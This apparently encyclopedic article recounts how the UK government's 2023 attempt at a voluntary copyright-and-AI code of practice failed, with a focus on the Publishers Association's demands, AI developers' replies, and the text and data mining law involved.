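# The UK Publishers Association and the failed code of practice on copyright and AI

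## The copyright dispute and the code promised in March 2023

In March 2023 the UK government promised a voluntary code of practice on the use of copyright works to train artificial intelligence (AI). AI companies and the copyright owners of books, articles, music and pictures were to agree on how the companies could get permission to copy those works. On 6 February 2024 the government confirmed that the two sides could not agree, and it never published a code.

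The Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government agency responsible for copyright policy, ran the talks. The Publishers Association, the trade body for UK publishers of books, journals, audio and electronic works, took part. Its position dated back to 2011, when ministers backed a proposal to let researchers analyse works by computer without infringing copyright. Richard Mollet, then the association's chief executive, objected that this would overload networks, expose publishers to commercial risk and put the UK at a disadvantage to other EU countries, as the law firm Pinsent Masons (2011) reported. He wanted the government to simplify licensing instead. The new rule came into force in 2014 in a narrow form, and the later dispute was largely about whether to widen it.

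### The law as it stood

Copyright gives the owner of a work control over copying it. Anyone else needs a licence (the owner's permission, usually for payment and on stated terms) unless the law contains an exception for that kind of copying. Text and data mining means copying and analysing works by computer to extract patterns or information. In the UK debate, AI training counts as a form of text and data mining, so the argument over what developers may train on became one about the mining exception.

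That exception is section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. A person with lawful access to a work, for instance through a subscription, may copy it for a computational analysis of anything recorded in it. The analysis must be for "the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose", and the copy must carry an acknowledgement unless that is impossible. Passing the copy to someone else, or using it for any other purpose, infringes copyright unless the owner has authorised it. If a publisher's contract forbids copying that the section allows, that term is unenforceable.

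A company training a commercial model cannot meet the research condition in section 29A. In its October 2021 consultation paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, the UK Government therefore said that commercial miners were likely to need licences, though it also listed a limited exception for temporary copies. Section 29A does not cover the database right, a separate fifteen-year right that protects substantial investment in compiling a database, so even a university needs a licence to mine a database protected by that right.

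This benefited publishers, who could sell a company access to their journals and then charge again, or refuse, when the company wanted to mine them. Several attempts to change the statute have failed. The government abandoned the latest in March 2026, according to the Law Gazette.

### The exception of 2022

The consultation ran from 29 October 2021 to 7 January 2022. Besides leaving the law unchanged, ministers offered four options. The least interventionist was to improve licensing through educational materials, model licences or codes of practice. Officials argued that a licence can give data miners more certainty than an exception and provides copyright owners with an income. They also noted the cost of finding owners and drawing up agreements, and admitted they had little data on how much licensing for mining took place. The next option would have extended section 29A to commercial research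 and to databases.

The remaining two would have let anyone with lawful access mine works for any purpose. One followed EU law by letting each rightsholder (a person or company that owns or controls copyright or a related right) opt out of having its works mined. The other had no opt-out and resembled Japan's law. The government wrote in the consultation paper that this version would be the least favourable to rightsholders.

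On 28 June 2022, after receiving 88 written submissions, the Intellectual Property Office announced in *Artificial Intelligence and IP* a planned exception to copyright and the database right that "allows TDM for any purpose" (TDM is text and data mining), with lawful access as the main safeguard. The UK Government's press release, also titled *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, said rights holders could still charge for access but could not charge extra for mining. They also could not contract out of the exception, according to a passage of the full government response that the intellectual property firm Zacco quoted in *UK Government publishes its response to a public consultation*. Ministers presented the plan as a use of the UK's freedom to write its own copyright law after leaving the EU. Research Libraries UK and the acting chair of the AI Council welcomed it.

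Within weeks, the Publishers Association and seven other bodies, some of which run collective licensing on behalf of many rightsholders, wrote to the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, to object. According to the Publishers Association's notice *The Publishers Content Forum raise concerns over new copyright exception*, they complained that the exception would let "any entity anywhere" mine text and data for free and for any commercial use. This was a fair description for material on the open web but too strong for paywalled journals, which miners would still have had to pay to access. Publishers of those journals would have lost the separate payment for mining and the power to refuse it. The signatories also questioned whether the exception was compatible with the Berne Convention and the TRIPS Agreement, treaties that limit the exceptions a country may make to copyright.

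ALPSP (2022), the association of learned and professional society publishers, also opposed the plan. It told the IPO in August that it feared for smaller publishers in particular, and that the mere threat of an unrestricted exception was confusing rightsholders, technology companies and investors. In January 2023 a House of Lords committee called the plan "misguided" and wanted it paused immediately, according to *AI and the creative industries* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

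On 31 January 2023 George Freeman, the minister responsible for both AI and intellectual property, was still telling Parliament, in a written answer headed *Copyright* (2023), that officials were consulting on "implementation options" and would decide on next steps later. The next day, he told a Commons debate that "we will not be proceeding with the proposals". He called them "not correct" and said that officials should have picked up the strength of feeling before announcing anything. Pressed by an MP, he conceded that this was not yet formal government policy, because ministers still had to clear it with one another. He also said that the plan had come out after he left the government during the political turmoil of 2022. That is hard to reconcile with the press release of 28 June, which quotes him as science minister promising that the new rules would be "a catalyst for our innovators".

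Freeman still wanted to solve the problem behind the plan. He told MPs that researchers in the life and social sciences could negotiate well enough with an obvious owner such as a university, but often could not find anyone to ask about using material on the internet. He thought the IPO had been "asking the right questions" and promised more consultation.

Dan Conway, by then chief executive of the Publishers Association, said it was "grateful to government for listening" and that publishers were ready to work with ministers so that the creative industries and the AI sector could grow together. The International Publishers Association published his statement. At that point the Publishers Association had what it wanted, since the law had not changed and nobody had yet asked publishers to give anything in return.

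### What Vallance recommended and what the government accepted

Six weeks later, on 15 March 2023, the subject came up again in a report commissioned by the Chancellor. *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (Vallance, 2023), on digital technologies, was the first in a series on regulating new technologies by Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. In his second recommendation, Vallance asked the government to "announce a clear policy position" on intellectual property and generative AI, so that innovators and investors would know where they stood. He wanted this done quickly because industry had persuaded him that the UK had 12 to 24 months to become one of the top places in the world to build companies making foundational AI.

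Vallance's reasoning heavily favours developers, although the headline is neutral. He argued that if ministers wanted an innovative AI industry, they should enable the mining of available data, text and images as inputs and rely on existing copyright law to deal with outputs. They should work with the AI and creative industries on ways to enable mining "for any purpose", including the mining of databases and publicly available content under copyright. A developer could then train on a novel without infringing copyright, and the novelist would have a claim only if the model's output copied the book.

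This was also the purpose of the exception that Freeman had just disowned, stated in the same three words. Vallance did not call for an exception, and "develop ways to enable" could include other means, such as licences. But his recommendation did not mention licences or payment, and he warned that restricting access to training data would probably put the UK at a disadvantage.

To help rightsholders, he wanted the IPO to tell AI firms more clearly what the law required of them, pool information about large-scale infringement by AI, and encourage tools that help owners enforce their rights. He also recommended, in half a sentence, "a code of practice", together with a requirement to label altered images as AI-generated or AI-assisted, but he did not say what the code should contain.

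HM Government (2023) replied the same day that it "accepts all of the report's recommendations", but it accepted this one only in part. Ministers took up the three enforcement tasks and promised the guidance to AI firms by the summer. On inputs, the heart of Vallance's argument, they did not commit to enabling mining for any purpose. The code, which he had mentioned in passing, became the main instrument. The IPO would convene a group of AI firms and rightsholders to identify the barriers that miners face, and then produce the code "by the summer". The code would give AI firms guidance on getting access to copyright works and ensure protections for rightsholders on model outputs, such as labelling. A firm that committed to it could expect a rightsholder to offer it a "reasonable licence".

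A developer needs a licence when the law does not already let it copy. By promising licences, the government was therefore assuming that training on protected works would still require permission, at least where no exception applied. Vallance had wanted to ease that requirement. Strictly speaking, ministers could say that they had accepted the recommendation, since its headline asked only for a clear position, but they had announced only a process for reaching one.

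The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Another change of tack*, saw the change of direction as a move back towards the licensing option of the 2021 consultation, which had already mentioned codes of practice. Adam Williams, the IPO's chief executive, reportedly said the idea was "to make licences more available for people who want them". Freeman confirmed on 2 May, in another written answer headed *Copyright* (2023), that the code would replace the broad exception.

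### The terms of the exchange

The government described the bargain in one sentence and never published a fuller version, so much of what follows is inferred from the wording of that sentence.

An AI firm would commit to the code, which presumably meant labelling its outputs and meeting the code's other requirements. Licensing would ordinarily also mean paying. In return, the firm could expect offers of licences on reasonable terms, giving it a lawful way to get material that it otherwise had to negotiate for with each owner or do without. The rightsholder would give up some of its freedom to refuse a licence or set any price it liked. It would get labelled outputs, probably some income, and a public acknowledgement that developers needed its permission.

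That put the code somewhere between the two regimes in dispute. Existing law let a publisher refuse a commercial miner for any reason. The exception proposed in 2022 would have stopped publishers from refusing miners who had lawful access, or charging them for the mining. The code's exact position depended on words that the government did not define.

The word "reasonable" was the most obvious ambiguity. Slaughter and May asked what a reasonable licence would look like and whether there would be a fee at all. The firm also wondered whether the UK was moving towards a version of FRAND, the system under which owners of patents essential to a technical standard undertake to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. In a FRAND dispute, the parties can ask a court to settle the terms, but the government named nobody who would decide whether a publisher's price for a backlist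 of novels was reasonable. Nor did it propose a basis for judging the price, such as the number of works, the size of the model or the revenue it earned.

The wording also left unclear whether a rights holder could refuse a licence. A firm could "expect" an offer, which is weaker than being entitled to one, and the offer would come from "a rights holder", which might mean every owner whose works the firm wanted or only some owner. On the stronger reading, a publisher that had joined the code could not withhold its list from training, even if its authors objected. On the weaker reading it could, and a firm might sign the code without getting the licences it wanted. The code's voluntary form made this harder to resolve, because a trade body such as the Publishers Association can recommend a code to its members but does not own their copyrights and cannot grant licences to them merely by agreeing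 a text.

The government also did not mention training that had already happened. It wrote of helping firms to "access" works, which refers to future use. By the spring of 2023 developers had trained large models on enormous collections of text and images, and rightsholders had begun to sue. A licence for future copying does not necessarily release a firm from claims over past copying, and a rightsholder with a good claim would want to be paid for giving it up. A developer that maintained it had not needed a licence before might hesitate to take one. The code could have provided for a settlement, required a payment for past use or expressly left old claims alone, but the government did not indicate a preference.

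It did warn that legislation might follow if the parties failed to agree or did not adopt the code. In June, the Intellectual Property Office's *The government's code of practice on copyright and AI* (2023) softened this to legislation that "could be considered". Neither document indicates whom a new law would favour. Publishers could reasonably fear a return to the 2022 exception, which the same government had been defending a few months earlier and whose aim its chief scientific adviser had just endorsed. Developers could equally expect a law that tightened the rules on training, given how fast ministers had dropped that exception. If the talks collapsed and Parliament did nothing, section 29A would stay as it was, which by Freeman's account was what rightsholders had argued for in the consultation.

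## How the working group was set up and run

The government left a working group to turn that one-sentence bargain into a code. On 3 May 2023 Freeman told Parliament that the group would "develop licensing solutions" to the barriers miners faced. An MP had also asked whether members of the public working in the creative and technology industries could submit written evidence. Freeman replied that the government would seek evidence "from an appropriate range of sources" as the draft developed, but he did not name them.

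### Membership

The IPO consulted industry bodies and others, then invited the members and chaired the meetings. *UK's short-lived dream for a code of practice on genAI and copyright* (Trapova, 2024) reported that three other public bodies sent observers: the culture department, the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Competition and Markets Authority. The last had an obvious reason to watch, since rival companies that agree common prices or terms can break competition law.

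Trapova, an academic at University College London, named OpenAI, Stability AI, Microsoft and IBM among the technology companies. *The UK government's steps towards a code of practice on copyright* (Foerg, 2023) reports that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind also took part. The creative members included the BBC, the picture agency Getty Images, UK Music, the British Copyright Council and the Copyright Licensing Agency, which sells collective licences for copying from books and periodicals. UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, represented academics, and the British Library was also a member. Getty Images and Stability AI were fighting each other in court at the time.

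The best evidence that the Publishers Association belonged to the group is its own website, where it described itself as "part of a working group led by the Intellectual Property Office". The IPO published a list of members, but Trapova and Foerg each name only some of them, and neither names the association. A post by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Code of Practice on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, mentions "various media and publisher associations" on the creative side, but that phrase could equally describe the Professional Publishers Association or the Music Publishers Association, which are separate bodies.

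There is little reason to doubt the claim, because anyone with the IPO's list could have checked it. Conway also told a House of Lords inquiry on 7 November 2023 that his association supported the IPO's "voluntary round tables" and that the IPO was "doing a great job" with "lots of very difficult stakeholders" (transcript in Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, 2023). Neither source names the person who attended for the association.

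Publishers could also reach the IPO directly. Mollet, who had led the association in 2011, appeared beside Conway as a lobbyist for RELX, whose subsidiary Elsevier belongs to the association. He told the peers that RELX was talking to the IPO about getting developers to disclose, at least voluntarily, what they had trained their models on. He did not say whether those talks were part of the working group.

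### The terms of reference

The IPO published the terms of reference at the end of June, more than three weeks after the first meeting. Slaughter and May listed five aims:

- to identify creators' concerns about the use of copyright works, performances and databases by AI systems and their users
- to identify barriers to getting access to that material, including for text and data mining
- to outline ways of addressing those concerns and barriers
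- to set out commitments and expectations for AI firms' use of protected material and for the rightsholders who own it
- to identify, develop and codify good practice

Trapova divides the list slightly differently and treats the last item as the group's overall mandate.

The fourth aim comes closest to the bargain of March 2023. None of the five contains the word "licence" or "payment", although the IPO said on its web page that the code's purpose was to make licences more widely available. The aims also did not settle whether the group should deal with past training. Gill Dennis, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, called the terms vague because they did not indicate what practical solutions the work would produce (*UK AI copyright code expected this autumn*, Out-Law, the firm's news service).

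The group's remit covered database rights, performers' rights and moral rights as well as copyright. Performers' rights give actors and musicians some control over recordings of their performances. Moral rights include an author's right to be named and to object to a distorted version of the work. Slaughter and May had not expected such a broad scope, but noted that it still left out trade marks, which were also at issue in Getty's case against Stability AI. Including database rights was useful to publishers, because those rights protect many of their products. But publishers could not bargain away moral rights on an author's behalf, because these stay with the author even when a publisher owns the copyright.

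Members spoke under a version of the Chatham House rule, so nobody could tell outsiders who had said what. The IPO also stated in the terms that it would not publish summary notes, though it intended to release "some materials relating to the working group".

The IPO told members that, because this was a technical group, they were "not being asked to endorse outputs", either personally or for their organisations. An official from a trade body could therefore explore a compromise without first clearing it with every member company, and a developer's lawyer could help to word a clause without conceding the developer's legal position. But a text agreed in the meetings would have bound nobody. Because the code was voluntary, the commercially important decisions would have come later, and neither publishers nor developers could assume that the other side would make the promises it had helped to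 draft.

### The timetable

The group first met on 5 June 2023. Two days later Paul Scully, another minister in Freeman's department, told Parliament that the government still meant to have a code "by the Summer", which left about three months at most. The law firm Slaughter and May predicted "a long (if not endless) 'summer'" because it doubted that the code would be ready in time.

By the end of August, Out-Law understood that the target had moved to the autumn. A spokesperson for the Intellectual Property Office (IPO) told it that the group "continues to make progress in its discussions" and that the IPO believed these would end in agreement. The government said in a ministerial answer that members had asked the IPO for more time "to prepare a draft code of practice", and it promised a progress update on its website "shortly". The answer is undated on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes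 parliamentary records. The IPO published its page about the code on 29 June, and the page records no updates after that date.

The group met as a whole for the last time on 12 October, according to Out-Law's *UK AI copyright code initiative abandoned*. This date is Out-Law's understanding, not from an official document. Smaller meetings may have followed, and some contact certainly continued. On 14 November Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI and intellectual property, told the Lords that officials "continue to meet regularly" with rightsholders and AI laboratories (Parallel Parliament, 2023), though he may have meant separate meetings with each side. He described the goal as "a statement of principles and a code of conduct".

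In late October, Camrose was asked when the code would arrive and replied that he could not answer before the parliamentary session ended (Camrose, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*). In November the IPO told Out-Law that it intended to finish by the end of the year. Camrose cast doubt on that date when he gave evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee on 28 November. He told the peers that the government "had hoped" to have a code by then, but that participants on both sides had asked it not to go ahead until they had argued the matter out properly. He added that he would not allow "an endless talking shop". Out-Law reported these remarks in *UK government seeks AI copyright code conclusion in December* and went back to the IPO, which repeated that it meant to finish in December.

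Camrose's evidence is the fullest public explanation of the delay, and he did not blame either side for it. It also suggests the work had not got very far. Nearly six months after the first meeting, he said the current focus was developing principles "around which we may or may not be able to operate", with the code to follow. This and the earlier request for more time make it doubtful that the group ever had a complete draft, though members could have written parts of one.

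On 20 December the MPs on the Culture, Media and Sport Committee received the government's reply to a report they had published in August. The government wrote that working group members had been "highly engaged" and that it would set out the outcomes in early 2024, according to the committee's *Connected tech* (2024). If Out-Law's date is right, the full group had not met for almost ten weeks by then, but the reply did not indicate this. The group never met again. A minister later confirmed that it held no meetings in 2024, and in February of that year the government announced that the members could not agree a code.

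### The dispute over selection and secrecy

Trapova thought it sensible to bring the opposing camps together and called the exercise commendable, but she objected to how the IPO ran it. Anyone could respond to the 2021 consultation, but the IPO never issued an open call for working group members. It invited Stability AI and Getty Images even though neither had responded to that consultation. She accepted that their litigation made them good candidates, but argued that it could not be a sufficient reason for a seat. She also thought the IPO might easily have overlooked important groups. She found it unclear whether any member represented people who use Creative Commons licences, which give the public advance permission to reuse an author's work, or how UK Research and Innovation had gathered the views of the academics it represented.

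Creative Commons made its views known from outside the group by joining nine other organisations, including Wikimedia UK and Research Libraries UK, in an open letter to the IPO on 10 November. They wanted the code to make clear whether developers could train on public and legally accessed data, according to National Technology News' *Open letter urges government to clarify whether public data will be used*. In the letter, published as OpenUK's *Text and data mining (TDM) in the UK* (2023), they also demanded that companies such as journal publishers restore a researcher's paid access within 72 hours if they wrongly cut it off. The full group had probably held its last meeting by 10 November.

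Trapova also complained about the lack of records. The public had the terms of reference and the list of members, but no minutes, agendas or questions for discussion. She wrote "meeting(s?)" because she was not certain there had been more than one. The US Copyright Office, by contrast, held four listening sessions in 2023, on literary works, visual arts, audiovisual works, and music and sound recordings. It streamed them live to nearly 4,000 viewers and kept recordings, and its written consultation drew more than 10,000 replies. Trapova conceded that the United States is a much larger market with more pressure to be open.

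The comparison with the American office is fairer on how members were selected than on secrecy. The American office was collecting opinions, and its speakers could repeat their public positions without giving anything up. The British group was supposed to reach a compromise, which is harder when a trade body's members can watch it make an offer. Getty Images and Stability AI also had reason to be careful about saying anything the other might use in court. But the need for private bargaining does not explain why the IPO issued no open call for members, or why it could not have published agendas and an unattributed list of the points in dispute.

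The government has defended the secrecy on similar grounds. When an MP asked for the minutes, a minister replied that the terms of reference ruled out publishing summary notes "in the interests of enabling candid discussion", according to the answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The minister declined to publish the notes "at this time", also citing commercial confidentiality and the fact that the government was still considering the policy. The need for candour was strongest during the talks, and the other two reasons could lapse, so the government might still publish the notes later. Trapova noted that the records might also be open to freedom of information requests.

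The government has since published more detail about attendance. The UK government's *Copyright and AI technical working group* (2025) lists the organisations present on each date at the ministerial roundtables connected with the 2025 working groups, including the Publishers Association on 16 July. For 2023 there is only a list of members, which does not show who attended each meeting.

Without the notes, nobody outside the talks can say who proposed or rejected a particular clause, or whether the members ever discussed a price. The participants' statements to Parliament and the press show the positions they were willing to defend in public, but any of them may have offered more or less in private. Based on the public record, the Publishers Association could have suggested a compromise on past training that developers turned down, or refused one that developers offered.

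## What the Publishers Association asked for and how AI developers answered

Dan Conway gave the fullest public account of the Publishers Association's demands on 7 November 2023, about four weeks after what was probably the working group's last full meeting. He was giving evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was investigating large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he wanted developers to get permission before using a work, disclose what they had used, pay for it and credit it in the model's output.

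Conway had been asking for much of this since the summer. On 29 August he wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who was about to host an international summit on AI safety. The letter, the Publishers Association's *Global Summit on AI* (2023), made one request, for a strong government statement that developers should respect UK intellectual property law and obtain a licence before their systems ingest any content. Conway copied it to Viscount Camrose and to Adam Williams, whose agency was chairing the talks on the code of practice.

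On 31 October, the day before the summit, the association went further. It joined three bodies representing authors and their agents in asking for "acknowledgement of and recompense for the copyright infringement that has already happened", as quoted in The Bookseller's *Trade bodies demand protection and compensation for AI copyright infringements*. This demand covered past training, which ministers had left out of the bargain they described in March. The four bodies also wanted "urgent confirmation" that AI systems could not go on using protected works, according to the IET's *Authors and publishers call for regulations to stop AI using copyrighted works*.

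### How the demands would work

Permission had to come first because a developer cannot easily undo training. Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright academic at Brunel University London who gave evidence alongside Conway, told the peers that a developer can block certain outputs but cannot remove someone's data from an existing model. An objection therefore affects only future models, though a publisher whose books were used to train an existing one can still sue or ask for money.

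The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked whether creators would do better under an opt-out or under a rule that excluded works until the owner agreed. Conway did not answer. Bosher said that an opt-out made sense only as part of an exception, since copyright otherwise requires permission by default. Richard Mollet, speaking for RELX, said that the EU's opt-out for commercial mining "operates tolerably well". A publisher adds code to its site that allows mining, forbids it or requires a licence, and visiting crawlers (programs that collect web pages) read that code. Mollet admitted that this was harder for individual works circulating on the internet.

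That weakness matters more to some publishers than to others. Elsevier can put a notice on the platform where it sells its journals. A publisher of novels can do the same on its own website, but a pirate site offering those novels is unlikely to copy the notice. Conway's rule that permission must come first would protect both publishers, at least in principle.

At minimum, he wanted authors to be able to ask a developer whether it had trained on their books and get an answer. He conceded that this left the work to the author and would be inadequate on a large scale. He therefore suggested a central, searchable repository of citations and metadata (such as title and author) where rightsholders could look up their works without making a separate request about each one. He wanted developers to disclose both past and future training.

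Mollet expected developers to object that they had too much data to list. He replied that they were already handling that data, and that a responsible developer would know what was in its system. He pointed to an amendment to the EU's draft AI Act that called for a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the protected works used. Such a summary could be much less useful to an author than Conway's repository, because it might name a collection of books without listing the titles. Bosher explained that people wanted to know whether their works had been used so that they could enforce their rights. Developers were probably more worried about this than about the clerical work, since the repository's entries for past training would identify possible claimants.

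Conway proposed that developers pay through two kinds of licence. Owners of large and valuable collections, such as a dataset of clinical information or the Harry Potter catalogue, would deal directly with developers. Smaller publishers and smaller AI firms, which could not negotiate many separate deals, would use voluntary collective licensing. He admitted that the collective licence was "not on the market yet". Scientific publishers were further along. Mollet said they had sold mining licences to researchers and large companies for years and could adapt them for AI. Neither man suggested a price or a way of dividing the money between publishers and authors.

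Attribution was the least developed of the demands. Conway linked it to a problem Mollet had described. After ChatGPT came out, researchers asked Elsevier for papers that ChatGPT had mentioned but that did not exist. A system can easily credit an article that it looks up and summarises. But a language model can also write a sentence by predicting one word after another from patterns in a huge number of texts, and then there may be no particular work to credit. Conway did not say what he would require in that case.

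### The "legislative handbrake"

Baroness Harding asked how the UK could get from the present dispute to the system the witnesses wanted. Mollet was optimistic, asking "Are we that far apart?" and pointing to the talks on the code. Conway said he agreed, but his answer was much more pessimistic. He said technology companies had "still not acknowledged that copyright applies" and that without that acknowledgement the voluntary process would "run aground".

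He wanted the government to publish high-level principles "pretty urgently", stating that copyright and transparency applied. For transparency, it could borrow from the EU, the White House or the G7. He supported a voluntary code, backed by a "legislative handbrake" in case the talks failed. He did not describe the legislation, but later in the session he asked policymakers to make their principles binding, so he probably meant a law that confirmed the need for licences and required disclosure.

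He did not want to wait for the courts. He said litigation could last a decade and each case would usually concern one set of rightsholders and one company's models. In March 2026 the same committee noted that no UK court had still ruled on whether unlicensed training infringes the right to control copying, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze*.

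Conway evidently used "copyright applies" to mean that developers needed a licence. The phrase can also mean only that books are protected and that copying them needs some legal justification, which a developer could accept while relying on an exception. But Lord Foster had just reminded Conway that Google, Amazon and Meta all professed to comply with intellectual property law, and Conway answered that they did not. A developer that accepted Conway's meaning would have given up its main legal defence before licence negotiations were finished, a week after publishers had publicly asked for compensation for the past.

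### Books3 and the copies made in training

Conway's most concrete evidence was Books3, a collection of 120,000 pirated books that he said publishers knew large language models had ingested. The Bookseller credited *The Atlantic* with exposing it. Conway also argued that the models' outputs showed they had ingested published books, but he gave the peers no examples.

Books3 is strong evidence that someone trained models on books without paying for them. It is weaker evidence for his general claim that the companies were breaking UK law, because he did not identify the models or say where the copying had happened, and UK copyright law governs copying in the UK. Mollet himself raised the problem of location when Lord Foster asked how Google could claim to be compliant. He said that the companies were operating in another jurisdiction and that some people maintained that American law allowed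 the practice, though RELX's lawyers disagreed. Bosher thought that training without a licence was infringement but would not say that all AI infringed, because outsiders could not see what most developers had used. She knew that one company, Musiio, had obtained licences, but only because she had spoken to its founder.

After talking to technical experts, the association believed that developers infringed copyright when they collected works for training, when they stored them and when they handled them. Harding asked Conway about the developers' best-known reply, that a model might be reading the books rather than copying them. Conway answered that a computer has to copy the text to process it, and that copyright covers copying.

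A week later, Owen Larter of Microsoft told the committee that a language model learns "the associations between different ideas" and is "not necessarily sucking anything up from underneath", according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's second *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). That may be a fair description of the finished model, but Conway was talking about the copies a developer makes while building it.

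He was on much weaker ground with the exception for temporary copies, which he expected developers to use. He told the peers that it applied only if "the original work should not have any economic value", and added that he represented a £7 billion industry. The statute does not contain that condition. Under *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Section 28A* (1988), a temporary copy does not infringe if it meets all of these conditions:

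- it is transient or incidental
- it is an integral and essential part of a technological process
- its sole purpose is to enable either a lawful use of the work or an intermediary's transmission of it across a network
- it has "no independent economic significance"

The last condition concerns the value of the temporary copy, so the original can be worth any amount. Conway's reading would make the exception nearly useless, because most works that people want to copy are worth something to their owners. In 2013 the Supreme Court applied the section to the copies that a computer makes when someone browses the web. Stickler and Hopkins (2013), in *Case Comment*, explain that the case arose from a service supplying headlines and extracts from newspaper websites, which had economic value.

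The size of the publishing industry therefore does not support his argument, but his conclusion may still be right for other reasons. A collection of books that a developer keeps and reuses is hard to call transient, and Conway had already told the committee that developers store what they collect. A developer would also have to show that the copy served a lawful use, and the lawfulness of training is in dispute. Even the economic condition could favour publishers if they applied it to the copies themselves. A cleaned-up set of texts that can train one model after another arguably has a value of its own, unlike a copy that sits in a computer's memory for a moment while a program analyses a page.

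The exception might therefore excuse one copy and not another. The association's argument about several stages of copying is more useful than Conway's point about value, because a publisher needs only one unexcused copy to have a legal claim. But to prove that claim, the publisher would need to know how the developer collected the text, how long it kept the text and what it did with it, and developers were not disclosing this.

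### What Camrose had already conceded

The government had accepted part of Conway's argument more than three months earlier. On 24 July 2023 Camrose told the Lords that anyone who copied works "in order to extract data" was infringing copyright if no licence or exception covered the copying (Hansard, *Monday 24th July 2023*, 2023). His statement favoured publishers on the question of reading and copying, since it accepted that extracting data can involve infringement and meant that developers needed a licence or an exception.

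But in his next sentence, Camrose said that litigation was under way over exactly what the exceptions permitted, and that he would not comment on it. A developer that believed section 28A covered its training could have agreed with everything he said. He did not tell developers to disclose their sources, and he did not mention payment for past use.

Five weeks later, Conway wrote to Sunak asking for a statement that developers should obtain a licence in advance, with no reference to exceptions. Publishers wanted the government to say that no exception helped commercial developers. Section 29A clearly did not, since it covers only non-commercial research, but Camrose had left open whether section 28A did.

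### The developers' case

A July 2023 account of what developers said in the talks came from a rightsholders' representative, so the developers' own submissions to the Lords inquiry are a better guide to their position.

In written evidence dated December 2023, OpenAI (2024) argued that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models" without copyrighted material, because copyright covers almost everything people write or draw, including blog posts, forum posts and scraps of software code. It said a model trained only on books and drawings more than a century old might be "an interesting experiment" but would not meet people's needs. The company believed that "legally copyright law does not forbid training", but it cited no statute and did not say which country's law it meant.

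OpenAI also told the committee that it let websites block its crawler and let creators withdraw images from the training of future image generators. It had signed an agreement with the Associated Press and expected to sign more. It said such agreements were meant to give it access to material that was "otherwise inaccessible" and to let it display content in ways that copyright law would not otherwise allow. It did not offer to pay for training on pages it could already reach.

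Meta similarly argued that mining publicly available, legally accessed works did not infringe copyright and should need no licence, according to the summary of its submission in Mishcon de Reya's *Government confirms failure to reach agreement on copyright/AI Code of Practice* (2024). Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told the peers on 14 November that he was wary of forcing developers into "bespoke agreements with individual rightsholders" or making them pay for content that had no economic value for them. He said assessing each piece of content separately was not feasible at the scale involved, and he preferred robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers whether they may collect its pages. But robots.txt gives control to whoever runs the website, who may not own the work.

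The open letter of 10 November from library, open-data and technology groups contained the fullest legal argument. Its signers, who included the software industry body BSA, wanted the code to confirm that anyone could mine material on the open web without a licence. They relied partly on the rule that copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself, and partly on implied licence, the doctrine that an owner's conduct can amount to permission. They also cited existing exceptions but named only the non-commercial one in section 29A. The text published by OpenUK lists the United States, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and Japan as countries with more generous rules.

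The letter's practical arguments were stronger. The signers wrote that machine learning needs large and varied data to be accurate and unbiased, and that having to get a licence from every rightsholder would burden small firms and open-source projects most. They pointed out that people also mine text for healthcare, climate research and finance. They complained that the code of practice meetings had "focused on the requests of the creative industries" and wanted any rules for those industries to deal with AI outputs relevant to them.

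Larter cited the letter with approval and supported an exception for mining. He told the peers that a shortage of good data would make models less safe and less capable, and that if data became too hard to obtain, only very large companies could train models. Lord Foster asked him repeatedly whether creators should be paid when a company used their work commercially. Larter answered by referring to the EU and Japan, although in the EU a rightsholder can opt out and then demand a licence.

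Models plausibly get worse with less data, but OpenAI and the signers of the letter gave no figures for how much worse. Needing data doesn't by itself justify getting it free, since a licence also provides access. The better argument for free use is the cost of making licensing deals. No developer could find and pay everyone who has ever written a forum post, and each post would be worth almost nothing to the developer even if the whole collection were essential. Collective licensing would help only where the copyright owners had joined a scheme.

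Publishers are much easier to find, because they have catalogues, contracts and staff who sell rights. Mollet's account of scientific publishing shows that some already sold licences for mining. The developers' case was therefore strongest for material whose owners the Publishers Association did not represent. It was weakest for Books3, because their argument was about lawfully accessed works and Books3 contained pirated ones. Even the exception ministers proposed in 2022 would have required lawful access.

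Developers still argue against licensing content on the open web. In the committee's later inquiry into AI and copyright, a witness for a developer said of freely available web content, "we do not believe that we should license that content", according to a transcript published by UK Parliament.

### RELX and the overlap between the two sides

RELX both published and developed AI. It owned Elsevier, a member of the association, and the legal publisher LexisNexis. It also sold data analysis to banks and other businesses, and Mollet said it had worked on AI for 20 years. It combined its own content with other people's data and applied AI tools to the result. Mollet saw no contradiction in doing both. He argued that copyright gave RELX a reason to invest in accurate, peer-reviewed material, which developers needed if they wanted reliable outputs.

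Bosher gave more evidence that neither camp was united. She said that many technology firms had not chosen the broadest exception when the government consulted on text and data mining, and that Google already licensed song lyrics from the music industry for another of its services.

RELX, however, owned much of the material it wanted to analyse and could charge others for using it, so a strict licensing rule would bring it income as well as costs, while a start-up with no archive would have only the costs. RELX also needed quick legislation less than a publisher of novels did, because it already had licences to sell and platforms where it could post its terms. Mollet told the peers that the government was "getting it right by not hastening to regulation", only minutes after Conway had asked for binding principles.

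## Why the talks failed and what became of their aims

On 2 February 2024 the House of Lords committee that had questioned Conway and the developers published its report, which largely took the publishers' side. The peers did not think it fair for technology companies to use rightsholders' data commercially "without permission or compensation". They wrote that the government could not spend a decade waiting for the courts to build up case law. They called the IPO's talks "welcome and valuable", although the full working group had probably not met for sixteen weeks. They gave the talks only until spring, after which they said ministers should set out options and prepare to settle the dispute, by changing the law if necessary.

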